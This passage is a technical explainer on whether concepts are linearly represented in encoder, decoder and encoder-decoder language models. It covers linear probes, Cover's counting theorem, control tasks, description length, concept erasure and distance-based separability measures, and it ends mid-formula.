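# Linear representation of concepts in encoder, decoder and encoder-decoder language models

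## Three kinds of language model and what a linearly represented concept is

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict some parts of a text from other parts. The network represents each word as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Many properties of words and sentences are linearly separable in these vectors, meaning that a flat boundary separates the examples that have the property from those that lack it. Researchers have reported such linear structure for grammatical number, sentiment, truthfulness and many other properties.

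Language models come in three main designs. An encoder processes a text in both directions, a decoder processes it from left to right, and an encoder-decoder model combines the two. The designs are also trained on different prediction tasks, so their vectors may not represent the same concept in the same way. This question matters to people who build classifiers on a model's vectors, and to researchers who inspect those vectors to find out what information a model holds.

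### Tokens, hidden states and attention

All three designs are variants of the transformer, a network architecture from 2017. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a starting vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which outputs one new vector per position. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state, written h below. The smaller version of BERT, the best-known encoder, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, and the larger has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). A ten-token sentence produces 120 hidden states in the smaller model, so anyone who asks whether the model represents a concept has to choose which of them to examine.

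Layers move information between positions by attention. Leaving out some intermediate steps, the output at position i is a weighted average of the input vectors, zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ, where the weight aᵢⱼ depends on the vectors at positions i and j. An attention mask limits which positions each position can draw on by setting some of these weights to zero. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the encoder-decoder model T5, treats the mask as a major difference between the designs. A fully visible (bidirectional) mask sets no weights to zero. A causal mask sets aᵢⱼ to zero whenever j is greater than i, so no position receives information from later ones.

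### One sentence through three models

The T5 paper illustrates its training task with the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week". The same sentence can illustrate the other two designs if we treat each word as one token.

In an encoder, the hidden state at "inviting" can draw on both "Thank" to its left and "party" to its right. The usual training task is masked language modelling, which replaces a word such as "party" with a placeholder and has the model predict the missing word from the hidden state at that position. The word must be hidden because, as Devlin and colleagues point out, each word in a stack of bidirectional layers could otherwise "see itself" through its neighbours, which would make the prediction trivial. They picked 15% of the tokens at random as targets. Because the placeholder never appears when people later use the model, they replaced only 80%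 of the targets with it, replaced 10% with a random token and left 10% unchanged.

Encoders can use a masking ratio other than 15%, and they can restrict visibility in some layers. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, trained encoders with masking ratios between 3% and 50% and found that low ratios helped classification while high ones helped retrieval (finding documents that match a query). ModernBERT, a recent update of BERT, alternates global layers with local ones in which a position attends only to nearby positions, so a word still has access to the whole text, though not in every layer.

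A decoder applies the causal mask. Its hidden state at "inviting" draws on "Thank", "you", "for" and "inviting" itself, and the training target at that position is the next word, "me". At "me" the target is "to", and so on down the line. This is causal language modelling. In the notation of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, slightly expanded, the model learns a probability for the whole text as a product of next-token probabilities:

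p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

GPT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen are all decoders.

T5, the encoder-decoder, learns by filling in missing spans. Given "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", the training procedure replaces "for inviting" and "last" with distinct markers, so the encoder reads "Thank you (first marker) me to your party (second marker) week". The decoder then writes the first marker, "for inviting", the second marker, "last", and a closing marker. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) sets out the three patterns of attention involved. Input positions all attend to one another, each output position attends to itself and to earlier output positions, and every output position also attends to all the encoder's vectors, which is called cross-attention. Encoder-decoders can also be trained without span filling. Zhang and colleagues split each stretch of 2,048 tokens in half,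 gave the first half to the encoder and had the decoder continue it. For the example sentence, the encoder would read "Thank you for inviting me" and the decoder would write the rest.

Decoders now dominate among large models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to the success of GPT, and much less to any demonstrated weakness of the encoder-decoder design. Encoders are still used to process large amounts of text with little compute, as in search or the filtering of training data. New encoder-decoder models also still appear, some of them converted from decoders. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025), for example, builds them from already trained Gemma 2 decoders.

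Such conversions show that the mask and the training task are separate choices, although they nearly always go together. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes taking a small Gemma-3 decoder, removing its causal mask, adding a placeholder token and training it on masked words at a 30% ratio. All the weights carry over when the causal mask is restored. So if an encoder and a decoder separate a concept differently, the cause may be the mask, the training task or some other difference between the two models.

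### One vector for a whole text

For a property of a word, such as being plural, the obvious vector to examine is the hidden state at that word. Studying a property of a whole sentence requires a single vector for the sentence. Producing that vector is called pooling, and it is usually done in one of three ways.

BERT places a special classification token before every input, and that token's final hidden state can represent the whole text. However, Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation until someone fine-tunes the model, that is, trains it further on a particular task, because the original training shaped the vector for predicting whether one passage follows another. Researchers can instead average the hidden states over all tokens, as Park and colleagues do when they study the geometry of their encoders. With decoders, researchers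 often use the last token's hidden state, because the causal mask gives only the last position access to the whole text.

The effect of choosing a different vector can easily look like a difference between models. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, took sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" and tried to reconstruct each sentence's vector from its subject, verb and object. The reconstruction accounted for over 90% of the variation in three models designed to produce sentence vectors, including ModernBERT, but only for over 60% in three decoders, where they used the hidden state at the full stop. They suggest that this is because the full-stop vector had not been optimised to summarise a sentence. That seems plausible, and if it is right, the gap is weak evidence about decoders in general.

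### Linear separability

Suppose each example has a hidden state h and a label y, with y = +1 if the concept is present and y = −1 if it is absent. The two classes are linearly separable if there exist a weight vector w and a number b such that, for every example,

y(w·h + b) > 0

Here w·h is the dot product, the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries. The points where w·h + b = 0 form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. The inequality requires every example to lie on the side of the boundary that matches its label.

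Suppose two plural nouns have the vectors (2, 3) and (3, 2), and two singular nouns have the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0). With w = (1, 1) and b = −3, the score w·h + b is +2 for both plurals and −2 for both singulars, so the line h₁ + h₂ = 3 separates the two groups.

The standard example of a property that a line cannot separate is exclusive-or, which holds when exactly one of two conditions holds. Let h₁ be 1 if a review contains the word "bad" and 0 if it contains "good", and let h₂ be 1 if "not" comes before that word and 0 otherwise. The negative reviews are "bad", at (1, 0), and "not good", at (0, 1). The positive ones are "good", at (0, 0), and "not bad", at (1, 1). A line with the negative reviews on its positive side would need w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, and hence w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The point (1, 1) requires w₁ + w₂ + b < 0. Subtracting this inequality from the previous one gives b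 > 0, but the point (0, 0) requires b < 0, so no such line exists.

The two numbers fully determine the sentiment of each review, but a linear rule cannot recover it from them. Adding a third coordinate equal to h₁ × h₂ lets a linear rule separate the classes, with weights (1, 1, −2) and b = −0.5. A network's layers can perform this kind of re-coding, which is why a concept may not be linearly separable in one layer but become so in a later one.

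In practice, researchers relax the definition by fitting a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on some examples and reporting its accuracy on others. They test on separate examples because a hyperplane in 768 dimensions can separate 769 vectors in general position under any labelling, even a random one, so perfect separation of a small sample is not evidence that the model represents the concept.

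### Concept directions

We can think of a concept in vector space as a boundary, but also as the shift it produces. If adding a vector v to the hidden state for "king" gives a point near the hidden state for "queen", and adding v to the one for "man" gives a point near the one for "woman", then v is a concept direction, in this case from male to female.

The vector v can differ from the weight vector w of a good classifier, though the two can coincide. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example in which the concept "happy" adds the vector (1, 0) to a hidden state and the concept "cat" adds (1/2, √3/2), a direction 60 degrees away. If the cat direction itself is used to detect cats, by taking its dot product with the hidden state, a happy text without any cat scores 1/2. The vector (0, 2/√3) is a better detector because its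 dot product is exactly 1 with the cat direction and 0 with the happy one. A good detector for a concept has to be roughly perpendicular to the directions of the other concepts, so it can point well away from the concept's own direction.

Garg and colleagues express the distinction in terms of how many dimensions a model needs. Suppose there are m possible concepts, of which at most k are present in any one text. If any decoding method is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough to store all the concepts along directions and recover them. If the decoder has to be linear, the number required grows roughly with the square of k. So a model could store concepts as directions even if a linear classifier could not recover some of them. This result is theoretical and does not show that any actual model does this.

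### The linear representation hypothesis

The king and queen arithmetic goes back to word vectors from 2013 and was always less reliable than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

The general claim took its current form in Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), *Toy Models of Superposition*. They call a representation linear if features of the input correspond to directions, so that a hidden state is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The features may be complicated functions of the text, but the step from features to vector has to be linear. A model may also hold more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little, which they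 call superposition. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, then related the directions to measuring a concept with a probe and changing it by intervention, and found such directions in the decoder LLaMA-2. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes two forms of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak form, some or many of the features a network uses are directions, while in the strong form, all or nearly all of them are. He considers the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because finding many linear features is little evidence that the undiscovered ones are also linear.

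The strong form has some fairly clear counterexamples. Lee and colleagues cite findings that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Circular concepts can still be partly separable. A straight cut divides a circle into two arcs, so it can isolate Monday, or the weekend, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday together. Word order poses a different problem, because a plain sum of word concepts is the same for "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor". Zhang and McCoy therefore propose that models bind each word to its role before summing.

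The weak form has the opposite problem, because hardly anything could refute it. If a concept turns out not to be linear, a defender can reply that it wasn't one of the "some".

The evidence also comes mostly from decoders. In the table where Lee and colleagues collect supporting examples and counterexamples, every language model is a decoder except one older recurrent network. BERT and T5 do not appear. This is partly because the survey covers only work that uses the phrase, which leaves out an older literature on probing. Still, the claim that language models represent concepts linearly has mostly been about decoders.

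### What a testable claim has to fix

Lee and colleagues address this vagueness by requiring a claim about linear representation to name a model M, a location l inside it, a feature f, a distribution of data D and a tolerance for error ε. The feature is linearly represented if some linear map from the hidden states at l predicts its value with an average loss of at most ε over D. If the average loss is the fraction of mistakes, this means that a linear classifier reaches an accuracy of at least 1 − ε. "BERT represents plurality" is too loose to test until it is restated with these details, for example as "On English news sentences, a linear classifier can tell plural from singular nouns with at most 5% error from the hidden states at the noun after layer 8 of BERT."

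Each item on the list can change whether a concept counts as linearly represented. The survey's best example concerns how the feature is defined. In a GPT-style model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same squares as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. Training data also matter. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, two decoders, a linear map could capture the relation between countries and their capitals, which often occur together in text, but not the one between companies and their chief executives, which occur together less often.

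The definition also separates two kinds of claim that the literature tends to conflate. Claims about formation concern whether the feature becomes linearly readable at l, while claims about use concern whether the model's later computation relies on it. Researchers can test use by editing the hidden state, for instance by adding a concept direction, and checking whether the output changes as it should. A probe cannot test use, because it may detect information that the rest of the network ignores. Linear separability is a claim about formation, so comparing it between architectures does not show whether the models use the feature.

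In these terms, comparing architectures means changing the model M while keeping the location l, feature f, data D and tolerance ε fixed. This is easy for everything except the location. Layer 12 is the last layer of the smaller BERT but the middle of a 24-layer decoder, and depth matters because existing theory covers the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest separation in the middle layers. A classification token at the start of the text also has no counterpart in a left-to-right model, because the first position there has no information about the text that follows.

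M also combines several factors, so replacing BERT with Llama changes the mask, the training task, the size and the training data at once. The cleanest comparison so far uses a matched pair, an encoder and a decoder with the same data, size and recipe. *NeoMME* (2026) describes Ettin, a collection of such pairs in which even the order of the training data is the same. The mask and the training task still change together in these pairs.

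## Linear probes and the checks they need

A linear probe's score on unseen examples depends on whether the model represents the concept, but also on the length of the vectors, the number of examples and what else the vectors contain. Encoders and decoders usually differ in several of these ways, so comparing their raw probe accuracies can be misleading.

### Fitting a probe

Suppose the concept is whether a sentence is about physics. A researcher collects labelled sentences, runs each one through the model and stores one vector per sentence from a chosen layer. The model's weights stay frozen, so the probe can only use what the model already computes. The researcher then divides the vectors into training, validation and test sets. Sentences from the same article should go into the same set, because otherwise the probe can score well by recognising the article.

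The most common probe is logistic regression. It converts the score s = w·h + b into a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that the concept is present, and it chooses w and b to minimise

L(w, b) = (1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

where N is the number of training examples and each label yᵢ is +1 or −1. The first term is small when the scores are large and have the right sign. A score of +2 costs 0.13 if the label is +1 and 2.13 if it is −1.

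The second term penalises long weight vectors. Without it, the loss has no minimum on separable data. In the earlier example with four nouns, every score was +2 or −2 with the correct sign. Doubling w and b makes the scores +4 and −4 and lowers the loss per noun from 0.13 to 0.02, and each further doubling lowers it again. The researcher picks the penalty strength λ that gives the highest accuracy on the validation set, and then measures accuracy once on the test set.

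The penalty can distort comparisons between models. If one model's hidden states are ten times as long as another's, a weight vector a tenth as long gives the same scores, and its penalty is a hundred times smaller. The same λ therefore restricts the probe on the model with shorter hidden states much more. Rescaling each coordinate to the same variance and choosing λ separately for each model mostly solves this.

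Linear probes at least give stable results. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) trained 21 classifiers ten times each to label the semantic roles of prepositions. Logistic regression's accuracy varied by at most 0.66 percentage points between runs, while one small neural network's accuracy varied by almost 8.

### How many labellings a hyperplane can separate

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a theorem that specifies when a probe can fit random labels perfectly. The theorem is based on a count that Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace to the nineteenth-century mathematician Schläfli.

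Take N points in d dimensions and give each one a plus or a minus, which can be done in 2ᴺ ways. Assume that the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent, and consider only hyperplanes through the origin. The number of labellings that such a hyperplane can separate is

C(N, d) = 2 Σₖ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ (N−1 choose k)

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives this by adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a tiny shift of the hyperplane can then put the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension, so this happens for C(N, d−1) labellings. Hence C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and applying this rule repeatedly from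 C(1, d) = 2 gives the sum.

Probes also have an offset b, which works like an extra coordinate that equals 1 for every example, so d becomes d + 1. For the four corners of a square, a probe can then produce 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two it can't produce are the exclusive-or pattern from the film reviews and its reverse.

Now take 200 texts with vectors of 1,024 dimensions. The sum runs up to k = 1,023, but (199 choose k) is zero for k above 199, so the sum includes all the nonzero terms and equals 2¹⁹⁹. This gives C = 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, which is the number of possible labellings. If the points are in general position, a linear classifier can fit the physics labels perfectly, and it can fit labels assigned by coin flips just as well. Training accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model represents physics.

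Exactly half of all labellings are separable when N = 2d, and in high dimensions the fraction drops steeply from almost 1 to almost 0 around that point. Cover called this threshold the capacity and found that, with fewer training examples, different hyperplanes that fit the training data are likely to give a new example different labels. Texts with similar wording have similar vectors, so real hidden states may not be in general position, in which case fewer labellings are separable. The theorem is still a good guide to when perfect separation is meaningful.

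### Wider vectors and untrained models

The steep drop makes it hard to compare models with different numbers of dimensions. With 2,000 training texts, about 86% of labellings are separable in 1,024 dimensions but practically none in 768, according to Orhan's approximation for large N. The larger BERT could therefore pass a test of perfect separation that the smaller one fails, even if neither represents the concept. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized decoder, has 4,096 dimensions and a capacity of over 8,000 texts.

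Testing on unseen examples removes the crudest form of this advantage, because a probe that has memorised random labels does no better than chance on new ones. Width can still raise a probe's score, since a longer vector can hold more details that merely correlate with the concept, or lower it, since the probe has more weights to estimate from the same data. Zhou and Srikumar compared the last layers of the smaller and larger versions of BERT and of RoBERTa, a retrained and improved BERT, on five tasks. The smaller version scored higher every time. On part of speech, for example, the smaller BERT scored 94.1% and the larger 89.5%. Width therefore confounds comparisons between models, and we can't predict which model it will favour.

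One remedy is to train both probes on the same number of examples, preferably repeating the comparison at several sample sizes. A researcher can also reduce both sets of vectors to the same number of dimensions, usually with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. The reduction should use only the training set. Because it may discard a concept that lies along a direction of small variance, and may do so in only one of the models, results with the full vectors are worth reporting too.

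In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe on ELMo, a predecessor of BERT that reads text in both directions with recurrent networks. The probe assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. When they restricted it to ten directions learned during training, accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 97.0%. The probe therefore needs few dimensions to identify part of speech, although principal component analysis would not necessarily keep the right ten.

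The probe also reached 96.3% on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, against 97.2% and 96.6% for the two trained layers. An untrained network mixes information from neighbouring words at random, but the words remain identifiable, and a probe can learn which tag usually goes with each word. An accuracy of 96% is therefore not strong evidence of grammatical knowledge. A comparison of architectures needs an untrained copy of each model, because a different mask, width or depth can change what a random network preserves.

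### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang introduced a more direct test for memorisation, the control task. They gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Run", for example, might always be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

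A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network could have achieved this by memorising words, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Limiting the network to ten hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help.

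This is a good argument for linear probes, but it is weaker for concepts that involve more than one word. Hewitt and Liang used a bilinear probe, the closest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of vectors, to predict which word another word depends on grammatically. It reached 89.0% accuracy, while a network with one hidden layer reached 92.3%. They suggest that the vectors contain some information about sentence structure that the bilinear probe cannot use.

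Selectivity can also reverse a ranking based on accuracy. ELMo's first layer beats its second on part-of-speech accuracy by 0.6 points, but the second layer is more selective by 5.4 points. Words are easier to identify in the first layer, which may explain its higher accuracy. The same reversal could happen between an encoder and a decoder if one preserves the current word better.

Low selectivity does not show that the concept is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats it as inconclusive, since the probe may or may not have used a shortcut. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more basic objection. Its probe, which prompts the model for the answer, scored 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, although other tests in the paper indicated that it learned very little by itself. Hewitt and Liang assume that the probe itself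 must learn a control task, but the random tags depend on word identity, which hidden states contain. A high control score may therefore come partly from the representation. I think selectivity measures how much more accurately the probe predicts real labels than labels based only on word identity, rather than how much the probe learned by itself.

Control tasks need adapting when the concept is a property of a whole text, because the same text rarely appears twice. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) describes shuffling the labels among the examples, training the probe on them and averaging over ten repetitions. A probe trained on shuffled labels should score close to chance on unseen examples, so this control gives a baseline but doesn't detect shortcuts. A better control imitates the shortcut that the researcher suspects.

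*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes in two decoders to predict whether a hidden state from the model's written-out reasoning will produce a success when researchers copy it into another run. Hidden states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among hidden states at the same position. AUROC measures the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. The real probes' AUROC is higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

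### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much effort a probe needs to predict the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort in bits. The description length is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both have the hidden states.

In their online code, the sender transmits the first small block of labels without any compression. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the end. With K possible labels and blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

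L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels of block i+1 | hidden states of block i+1)

where p_θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. A label costs few bits if the probe gave it a high probability. If a simple rule connects the hidden states to the labels, the probe finds it early and the later blocks are cheap. An alternative, the variational code, sends the probe's weights explicitly and charges for their complexity. The two codes gave similar results.

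Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a neural-network probe. On ELMo's bottom layer, which represents words without their context, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). The online code took 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, so the real task was still easier as measured by description length. On the next layer, the code took 515 kilobits for the random tags and 96 for the real ones. Over 950,000 training words, these totals are about 0.54 and 0.10 bits per word, compared with roughly 5.5 without compression.

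Description length also separates trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy does. In a second part-of-speech experiment, probes on the first contextual layer reached 97.8% accuracy with the trained model and 95.7% with a randomly initialized one, while the online code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits, respectively.

The checks do not always rank layers the same way. For part of speech, ELMo's first contextual layer does better than its second on description length, but the second does better on selectivity. I think both results can be correct, because the first layer preserves word identity better, which may make the labels easier to learn from it. Researchers have to decide which of these properties they want to compare.

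Neither check makes scores for different concepts comparable. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) recovered speaker identity from a speech model with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%. They warn that these scores do not show which of the two shapes the hidden states more. They reverse the probe, predicting hidden states from labelled features and then leaving out one feature at a time. In their text and speech models, grammatical features improved the prediction even when information about the words themselves was available.

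### Testing for a boundary directly

Zhou and Srikumar's method, DirectProbe, does not train a probe. It starts with every training example as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters that have the same label. It rejects a merger if the convex hull of the new cluster, the smallest convex region containing its points, would overlap the hull of a cluster with another label. A hyperplane can separate any two convex hulls that do not overlap, so if the procedure ends with one cluster per label, every pair of labels is linearly separable.

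On a part-of-speech task with 17 labels, the procedure ended with 17 clusters for both sizes of BERT, the smaller RoBERTa and ELMo. For RoBERTa-large it ended with 1,487, and Zhou and Srikumar conclude that this model's vectors are not linearly separable.

The difference is smaller than it looks from these numbers. A linear classifier still reached 99.97% training accuracy on RoBERTa-large, misclassifying about 5 of the 16,860 words. RoBERTa-large also did better than BERT-large on unseen words, with 94.3% against 89.5% for the best classifier on each. Strict separability depends on a handful of difficult or mislabelled examples, which is a good reason to allow some error.

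Cover's count also makes the positive results weaker evidence. An average pair of the 17 labels has about 1,980 training words. In 1,024 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate more than nine in ten random labellings of that many points in general position. In 768 dimensions it can separate almost none, so the result for the smaller models is stronger evidence. The preposition task has 46 labels and only 4,282 training examples, or about 186 for an average pair, and every labelling of that few points is separable. Pairs of common labels have more examples than these averages, so they are a harder test.

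### Concepts that a linear probe misses

A linear probe can miss a concept that is present, and it can also succeed without revealing how the model represents the concept. For example, suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal angles on a circle of radius 1. A probe for Monday can use Monday's position as its weight vector. Monday then scores 1, its two neighbours score 0.62 and the other days score less, so a threshold of 0.8 isolates Monday. The same method works for every other day. All seven linear probes would be perfectly accurate, but their accuracies would not show that the days form a circle. A linear probe would fail only on a group of days that are not consecutive, such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

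A model can also store a concept in the magnitude of a projection. Let p = w·h be the position of a hidden state along some direction, and suppose that p is close to 0 when the concept is present and close to −3 or +3 when it is absent. A linear probe cannot separate these cases using p alone, because its score at 0 is the average of its scores at −3 and +3. If both of those scores are negative, the score at 0 must be negative too. The probe can separate the cases if it also receives p² as an input.

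Trained networks can store a concept in a form that a linear probe misses. In a small classifier built on top of a sentence encoder, the sign of the projection on one direction showed whether a text mentioned food, while its magnitude showed whether the text mentioned a country. A linear probe for countries had an AUROC of 0.49, about chance, while a small neural network had 0.99. The hidden states came from the added classifier, so this result isn't evidence of how often encoders themselves store concepts this way.

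A low linear probe score can therefore mean that the concept is missing or that it is represented nonlinearly. Fitting a small nonlinear probe to the same vectors helps distinguish the two cases. If the nonlinear probe scores 95% on both an encoder and a decoder, while the linear probe scores 95% on one and 85% on the other, the models differ more in how they represent the concept than in what information they hold about it.

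### Removing a concept

A probe cannot show whether a model uses a concept, but researchers can test this by deleting the concept from the hidden states and checking whether the model's predictions change.

The simplest way to delete a concept is to project out the probe's weight vector w, replacing h with h − (w·h/‖w‖²)w. In the example with four nouns, w was (1, 1). The plural (2, 3) and the singular (0, 1) both become (−0.5, 0.5), and the plural (3, 2) and the singular (1, 0) both become (0.5, −0.5), so no classifier can now tell plural from singular. In a real model other directions usually still carry part of the concept, so researchers train a new probe on the projected vectors, remove its direction and repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing. This procedure, called iterative nullspace projection, can take many rounds, and each round may delete unrelated information that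 lies along the same direction.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes the linear traces of a concept in one step. It relies on the fact that a linear classifier cannot separate two classes with the same average hidden state. If the averages are equal, the average score w·h + b is the same for both classes, so the scores cannot all be positive in one class and all negative in the other. LEACE computes the linear edit that makes the averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible in squared distance. For a concept with two classes, it alters only one dimension. It does not target nonlinear traces. In the example with p near 0 or ±3, the averages are already equal if −3 and +3 are equally common, so LEACE would change nothing.

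Amnesic probing applies such a deletion inside a running model. Elazar and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021, used nullspace projection on BERT and checked whether this harmed its word predictions more than deleting the same number of random directions. They found that a concept's probe accuracy poorly predicted how much removing the concept harmed these predictions. Belrose and colleagues, who introduced LEACE in 2023, removed part of speech from every layer of Llama and Pythia models, which are decoders. This harmed next-word prediction much more than removing random directions did, which suggests that these decoders rely on part of speech.

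The damage from removing a concept is hard to compare between architectures, because the concept may matter more for filling in a hidden word than for predicting the next one. Removal tests are therefore better for testing whether each model uses a concept than for comparing how much the models rely on it.

### A protocol for comparing architectures

Suppose a researcher wants to compare BERT-large with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. A fair comparison could go as follows.

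1. Use the same examples and the same split for both models. For a property of words, put all occurrences of a word in the same set, so that memorised words cannot help on the test set.
2. Choose comparable vectors. If a model cuts a word into several tokens, take the last one in the decoder, since the earlier ones have no access to the rest of the word. For whole texts, try several kinds of pooling on both models.
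3. Fit a probe at every layer and choose the layer on the validation set. Picking the best test score would favour Llama, which has more layers and so more chances of a lucky result.
4. Rescale the coordinates, tune λ separately for each model and plot accuracy against the number of training examples. The largest sample should exceed 8,192, twice Llama's width, if enough labels exist.
5. Repeat the comparison with both sets of vectors reduced to the same dimension, for example 256.
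6. Run the same procedure on an untrained copy of each model and on a control task built around the likeliest shortcut, such as word identity, text length or position.
7. Fit a small nonlinear probe to the same vectors, with the same controls.
8. Report the uncertainty. With 500 test examples and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a one-point lead for either model could easily be chance.

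Distance ratios and manifold capacity can supplement these steps, since they describe the shape of the classes without relying on a single trained classifier.

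## Measures of separation from distances and geometry

Distance ratios, covariance comparisons and manifold capacity describe how the vectors of different classes lie relative to one another, without training a probe. Each can be low even for classes that a linear classifier separates almost perfectly. Most also depend on the coordinates in which a model stores its vectors, so using them to compare encoders with decoders is risky.

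### Separability ratios

A separability ratio is the average distance between vectors from different classes divided by the average distance between vectors from the same class:

ratio = mean d(u, v) over pairs from different classes / mean d(u, v) over pairs from the same class

The Euclidean ratio uses the distance d(u, v) = ‖u − v‖. The cosine ratio uses d(u, v) = 1 − u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖), which depends only on the angle between the vectors. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) reports both ratios and treats a ratio of 1 as no separation.

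The Euclidean and cosine ratios can differ greatly. In the first section's example, the plural nouns had the vectors (2, 3) and (3, 2), and the singular nouns had (0, 1) and (1, 0). Nouns of the same number are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, and nouns of different number are 3.00 apart on average, so the Euclidean ratio is 2.12. The cosine ratio is only 0.57, because the two singular vectors are at right angles to each other and the plural vectors point in directions between them. By cosine distance, a noun is closer on average to nouns of the other number than to nouns of the same number, even though the line h₁ + h₂ = 3 separates the classes perfectly.

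### A ratio of 1.009 with 99.87% accuracy

The Euclidean ratio fails in a different way when vectors have many coordinates. Suppose that each vector has 1,000 coordinates with independent normal noise of variance 1, and that the two class averages differ by 6 on the first coordinate only. Two vectors from the same class differ on each coordinate by a random amount with variance 2, so their squared distance averages 2,000. For two vectors from different classes, it averages 2,000 + 6² = 2,036. The ratio of typical distances is √(2,036/2,000) ≈ 1.009, barely above the value of 1 that would indicate no separation.

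A classifier that uses only the first coordinate, with its threshold halfway between the averages, is 99.87% accurate. Each average is 3 standard deviations from the threshold, so the classifier errs only when the noise exceeds 3 standard deviations toward the threshold, which happens 0.13% of the time.

The classifier has to estimate the right axis, but this doesn't take much data. With 100 examples per class, the squared length of the difference between the two sample averages is about 56, of which 36 is signal and 20 is noise. The classes are still 36/√56 ≈ 4.8 standard deviations apart along this slightly wrong direction, and a cut halfway between them classifies about 99% of examples correctly.

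For averages Δ standard deviations apart in d dimensions, the ratio is roughly √(1 + Δ²/2d). With Δ = 6, it is about 1.7 in 10 dimensions, 1.012 in 768 (the width of the smaller BERT) and 1.002 in 4,096 (the width of Llama 3.1 8B), although the best possible accuracy is the same in all three. Wider models can therefore have lower ratios for the same separation. Real hidden states concentrate their variance in fewer directions than this example, so width probably has a smaller effect on them, but a ratio near 1 is still weak evidence that a concept is missing. Ponde and colleagues found cosine ratios of 1.012 for hateful and other tweets in an encoder and a decoder, but a linear classifier could still be accurate with ratios that low.

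A better distance for this purpose divides out the noise. The Mahalanobis distance between two class averages μ₁ and μ₂ is

Δ = √((μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂))

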